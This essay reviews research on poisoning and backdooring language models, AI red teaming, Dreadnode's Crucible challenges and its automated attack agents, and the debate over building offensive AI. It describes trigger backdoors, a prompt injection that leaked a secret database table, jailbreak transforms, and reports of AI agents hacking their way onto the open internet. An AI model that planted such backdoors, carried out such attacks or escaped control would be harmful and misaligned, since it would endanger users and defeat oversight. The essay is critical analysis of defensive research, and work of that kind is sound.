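Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase, in language models of every size they tested. They trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents teaching the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. A hundred documents weren't enough, but the 250 that worked made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text.

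The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor depends on the attack. Models learn to produce gibberish easily, but a backdoor more useful to an attacker seems to need more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent produce a command that would download and run an attacker's program. They gave each test prompt 32 attempts and counted it as a success if any attempt produced the command. In one training run of a model with 4 billion parameters, the trigger was a rare string of characters. Poisoning 0.1% of the data (roughly 500,000 documents) gave a success rate of 20.0%, while poisoning 2,500 documents gave 1.4%. A more ordinary trigger, a file path containing the word "anthropic", reached 92.7% at the 0.1% level.

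The poison also has to survive the developers' filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted on ordinary websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a large public web crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality:

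0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into a dataset would require trying about 190,000 pages, and Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. But most of those attempts would fail because the page had no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 successful comments (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)), if moderators didn't remove them and the crawler returned to those pages.

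An attacker may not be able to plant a backdoor in every model with 6,300 comments. Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), while Graf's comments averaged under 40 words. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. Those claims had less effect after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. In the largest model tested, poison at 0.1% of the data raised the preference for a favoured brand by 19.0 percentage points before this training, but by only 2.6 points after it.

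### Whether AI red teaming belongs to security

Buying an expired domain requires no knowledge of machine learning, which supports the view that AI red teaming belongs inside ordinary security practice. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that AI red teaming is a specialised form of conventional red teaming. They say attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether it runs through the model or the software.

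They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. None of the conventional papers described exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning a system or agreeing terms with its owner beforehand. The two kinds of red teaming overlapped more in practice than in these papers. Silent Break's consultants attacked a machine-learning filter in 2019, and Pearce's team at Microsoft agreed rules of engagement before testing sensitive services.

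Sinha and colleagues also think AI testers should describe a realistic attacker and tell every affected company about a flaw, as security researchers do. In their example, researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different and that security's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. One real difference is that developers can usually patch software, while many weaknesses in models have no known fix. But security teams already deal with Spectre, a family of flaws in computer processors that has no general fix, by patching particular attacks and adding other layers of protection. The firewall in the scanning scenario similarly protects a model that will always be open to some prompt injection.

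Three of the same researchers had been more critical a year earlier, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The paper examined six public exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what AI red teaming was, who should do it or what they should report. All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The researchers concluded that presenting red teaming as the answer to every AI risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them safer.

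The release decisions are weak evidence of theatre, because a developer can fix a problem and then release the model. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more in private, and that the exercises found harms other tests had missed. Their complaint about definitions is stronger, and NVIDIA's use of the term is an example. The 2023 framework covers servers, networks and data, but *Defining LLM Red Teaming* (2025) uses the term for giving a language model inputs to see whether its outputs break acceptable standards. A company that says it has "red-teamed" a product could mean either kind of testing.

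Security practice can remedy some of this vagueness. Feffer and colleagues propose that testers record which version of a model they are testing, what threat they have in mind, who is on the team and who must fix the problems they find. A conventional red team would include much of that in its rules of engagement.

It is less helpful for deciding what counts as harm. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks on which they broadly agree, such as leaks of private data. Security teams are used to the second kind. In another of NVIDIA's seven scenarios, a model performs worse in certain regions. This can happen without an intruder or a broken boundary. Rules of engagement can settle who investigates, but not how large a difference between regions is acceptable.

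## Automating red-team work at Dreadnode

PyRIT automated sending and scoring prompts, but its users still had to know which attacks to run and write the code to run them. Dreadnode, the company Pearce and Landers founded, sells tools that pass more of this work to AI agents. Its product Spyglass attacks AI systems that customers have already deployed. Another product, Strikes, is an environment for training agents to hack software and networks. An early documentation page, *Strikes*, gives the product's ultimate goal as equipping a red team with an "army of reliable and highly capable agents". The sandbox classifier at Silent Break had earlier automated a much smaller part of red-team work.

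Dreadnode raised $14 million in a Series A funding round led by Decibel in early 2025, according to OODA Loop. In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, also took part. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Pearce pointed to what AI had done in other fields and asked, "why should offensive security be different?" A competitor, Armadin, raised $189.9 million in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Kevin Mandia's Armadin raises record $189.9M to develop AI-driven cyberattack simulation software* (2026).

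### People and scripts on Crucible

Dreadnode also runs Crucible, a free website of capture-the-flag (CTF) security challenges. A player solves each one by extracting a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately weak system. Players can type prompts into a chat window or send them with a program, for which Crucible provides sample code.

Pearce and six colleagues analysed 400 days of this activity, up to March 2025. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, counted 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges involving language models. They grouped the attempts into pairs, each consisting of one user and one challenge. Users solved 69.5% of the pairs in which they used any automation and 47.6% of those they tackled entirely by hand. The counts of solved pairs below follow from the paper's percentages:

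| Method | Pairs | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |
| Automation and manual work | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |
| Manual work only | 6,280 | 2,992 | 47.6% |

In one of the paper's examples, a challenge called popcorn, a chatbot had access to a database with a secret table named "concessions". After 613 failed attempts, one automated session sent a database comment that mentioned a table called "confessions". The chatbot refused the request but still listed the secret table's contents, including the flag. In another challenge, a person got the flag on the twelfth try by posing a riddle whose answer was 204 letters long and began with "g", as the flag did.

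The 5.2% figure is the share of user-challenge pairs that involved automation, though Mulla and colleagues variously describe it as the share of users and the share of attacks. Adding up the users who tried each challenge gives 6,627 pairs, of which 347 (5.2%) involved automation. Mulla and colleagues don't report how many people automated anything. If each of the 347 pairs belonged to a different person, it would be 21% of users.

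Either way, most of the work was manual, which fits an interview study in PLOS One by Nanna Inie and colleagues that described the red teaming of language models as a manual activity. The Crucible figures suggest that people worked this way out of habit, possibly to their disadvantage.

### Whether automation caused the success

Users chose their own method, so those who automated may have differed from the rest in other ways. They might have picked easier challenges, for instance, but the paper's figures for individual challenges suggest they didn't. If the automated pairs had succeeded only as often as manual ones did on the same challenges, about 48% would have ended in a solution, almost exactly the overall manual rate. Two challenges had no manual solutions, and leaving them out narrows the gap to roughly 72% against 54%.

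Skill and persistence are harder to rule out. Someone who writes an attack script probably knows more about security than the average visitor and has already decided to spend time on the problem. The median user sent 18 attempts, and someone who typed five prompts and quit counts as a manual failure.

The labelling adds to the difficulty because the number of attempts helped decide a session's label and also affects its chance of success. The researchers first used simple rules to label sessions as automated if they had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, and as manual if they had ten or fewer. They used these labels to train a classifier, which relied most heavily on the number of requests, and then had language models judge the sessions it flagged. About 2% of individual attempts in the study succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, ten attempts would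 produce at least one success 18% of the time and a hundred would produce one 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87), whether a person or a script sent them.

Automation lets people make a hundred attempts with little effort, which is a real benefit and probably the main one. But the people who chose to automate may also have been more determined, and these data can't separate the two effects. A fair test would assign users to a method at random and give both groups the same amount of time.

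Some of the secondary figures don't add up. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts in each of 868 automated sessions, which comes to about 410,000, nearly twice the number of attempts in the whole dataset. They also describe successful manual work as 5.2 times faster than automated work, but their medians of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes give a ratio of 7.7. They warn that this comparison is biased, since few people would write a script for a problem they could solve by hand in five minutes.

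*GPT-Red* (2026) reports that a model OpenAI trained to attack other models succeeded substantially more often than human red-teamers on the same prompt-injection tasks.

### Language models as the attackers

Crucible's users had to devise their own automation. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could solve Crucible's challenges without people devising the automation for them. Landers is a co-author of the paper, but Pearce is not.

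Each model received the same instructions and starter code as a human player. It wrote Python code, which a separate program ran in an isolated container, and used the output to decide what to try next. A run ended when the model submitted the correct flag or reached 100 steps. Most models had ten runs at each of 70 challenges, which covered image classifiers and other traditional models as well as chatbots.

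The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 challenges at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try repeatedly, and the second to a company planning to rely on a single automated test. Claude succeeded in 62% of runs on the main group of prompt-injection challenges, 26% on challenges that required breaking into the surrounding software, and 14% on challenges rated hard.

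Dawson and colleagues also claim that models were over 5,000 times more efficient than people on hard challenges. This greatly overstates the models' advantage. One challenge, turtle, took people an average of 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days, and took Claude 8.9 minutes. But the human times in AIRTBench appear to be measured as they were in the Crucible study, from a user's first attempt to the successful one, including nights, weekends and any weeks when the user did something else. The 8.9 minutes also leaves out Claude's nine failed runs at turtle.

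These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Dreadnode last updated the public dataset on 17 June 2025, so it has no results for 2026 models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that newer models, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were rapidly outpacing staged hacking challenges like these. Armadin's co-founder David Slater told Axios that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He added that such tests cover only the "bare bones fundamentals" and are far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

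### An agent that runs the assessment

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026) describes an agent that plans and runs a red-team assessment. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers complain that testers spend weeks assembling attacks from software libraries. Pearce wrote Counterfit to solve much the same problem, but the paper lists it among the tools that require too much expertise.

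A tester types a goal for the new agent in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 "transforms", which rewrite a prompt by translating it, encoding it or wrapping it in a role-play. It then writes and runs a Python script. A typical attack uses much the same loop as PyRIT, with one model writing the prompts and another scoring the replies. The agent can also run the SimBA and HopSkipJump attacks against image classifiers.

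The authors tried it on Llama Scout, a Meta language model, with 68 goals such as producing ransomware or a biased job advertisement. They wrote no code, and the agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours using three attack methods. They report an attack success rate of about 85%.

That figure is higher than most readers would expect from the results behind it. The judge model gave each attack a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target's reply complied with the harmful goal. The paper lists 401 full jailbreaks, in which the model produced what its developers had trained it to refuse, along with 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. Full jailbreaks therefore made up 59.5% of attacks. The 85% matches a different count, the 573 "findings" that scored at least 0.3:

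232 critical + 141 high + 48 medium + 152 low = 573, and 573 ÷ 674 = 85%

The first three groups add up to 421, the number of full and partial jailbreaks, so the 152 low-severity findings must be attacks that the paper also counts as refusals. Without them, the success rate is 62.5%.

Even the lower figure depends on the judge. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and scored the replies, and nobody compared its scores with those of human experts. Errors can accumulate because each attack made about 11 tries on average and kept the best. If a judge wrongly counted one harmless reply in 20 as a success, and its errors were independent, 11 harmless replies would produce at least one false success 43% of the time (1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43). Kimi K2's real error rate is unknown. The paper acknowledges that model judges can overestimate severity, and the software lets a person correct the labels.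 The score also measures compliance rather than harm, so a high score for a ransomware program doesn't mean that the program works.

The time saving is plausible but poorly measured. The work did take three hours, but the researchers timed no human team on the same 68 goals and say they haven't formally compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They expect a full assessment to take days.

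### The case for building attackers

The founders defend this work with a saying from the security industry, "offense drives defense". They told Decibel that technology is often dual use, and that the same Windows programming tools can help a hospital see more patients or help a criminal write ransomware. If they don't find out how far AI can go as an attacker, they said, "someone else will—and probably not with good intentions".

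The argument is that criminals will automate their attacks whatever security companies do, and that defenders who test only by hand will miss weaknesses that an automated attacker finds. Somebody typing prompts into popcorn, for example, would probably have given up long before the 614th. On this view, defenders should have the automated attacker first, in time to fix what it finds. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make a similar case on economic grounds. They argue that agents make it affordable to attack many targets at once, and that only defenders with offensive agents of their own can match that scale.

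The first step has held up well. An earlier study by the research organisation RAND found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made hacking skills much more widely available, even to people without expertise. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared seven models on two simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack. The models got further with more computing power, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

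Dreadnode has some evidence that an automated attacker can improve a defender. At Black Hat USA in 2026, its researchers Jayson Grace and Martin Wendiggensen described a team of attacking agents that broke into a laboratory network while defending agents investigated from the logs. Software turned a record of the attackers' actions into a rubric for grading the defenders, and the defenders then rewrote their own prompts and tools. After six rounds, their score on attacks not used in this training rose from 54% to 72%. The defenders only recommended fixes and did not have to stop any attacks.

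### Misuse, escapes and unfixed flaws

A tool that helps defenders find weaknesses will also help anyone else who gets hold of it. When Microsoft's interviewers asked Pearce in 2021 about the misuse of Counterfit, he replied, "I don't have a good answer for you." Decibel later asked the founders a similar question about Dreadnode, and they answered that attack and defence would both become autonomous and that they wanted well-meaning people to have these capabilities. That is a reason to build the tools, but it doesn't explain how to keep them from criminals. Dreadnode at first limited Strikes to "trusted partners". It has published the code of its red-teaming agent, although users need access to its platform.

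AI agents can be dangerous even when no criminal is using them. In September, Johnson (2026) reported in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others had hacked their way onto the open internet over the previous few months.

The incidents are directly relevant to Dreadnode, which trains agents to hack, although it is not among the companies named. AIRTBench gave its agents an internet connection, which they needed to reach Crucible. A firewall that allowed connections only to Crucible would have served the same purpose with less risk.

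The third step of the argument assumes that defenders will fix the flaws they find. If criminals can find the same flaws with similar tools, finding them first does little for a software maintainer who has no time to fix them. More automated testing would then only lengthen the list of known flaws, unless somebody also paid for the repairs.

### Whether ordinary controls are enough

Several security specialists think the alarm about AI attackers is overdone. Johnson quotes Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who recommends monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. These measures target agents that escape their developers' control and do less against criminals, who have no reason to restrict their own agents.

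MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) answers that part of the problem by pointing out that automated attacks are not new. The WannaCry ransomware spread by itself to between 3 million and 16 million computers. A new, empty web server would probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated hacking attempts a day. Defenders already cope with attacks at that speed, mostly without AI.

The comparison with WannaCry is fair on speed but weaker on adaptability. WannaCry used the same network flaw everywhere, so one patch protected a computer against it, but an AI agent that fails with one method can try another. It is uncertain how much this will favour attackers, and Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how far AI will improve the methods of attackers and defenders.

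Automated red teaming also complements ordinary controls, because a company can use it to test whether they work. Mulla and colleagues recommend limiting how many requests a user can send, which is one of the oldest controls. A cap of 50 attempts would have stopped the automated session on popcorn, but not the person with the riddle, who needed only 12.
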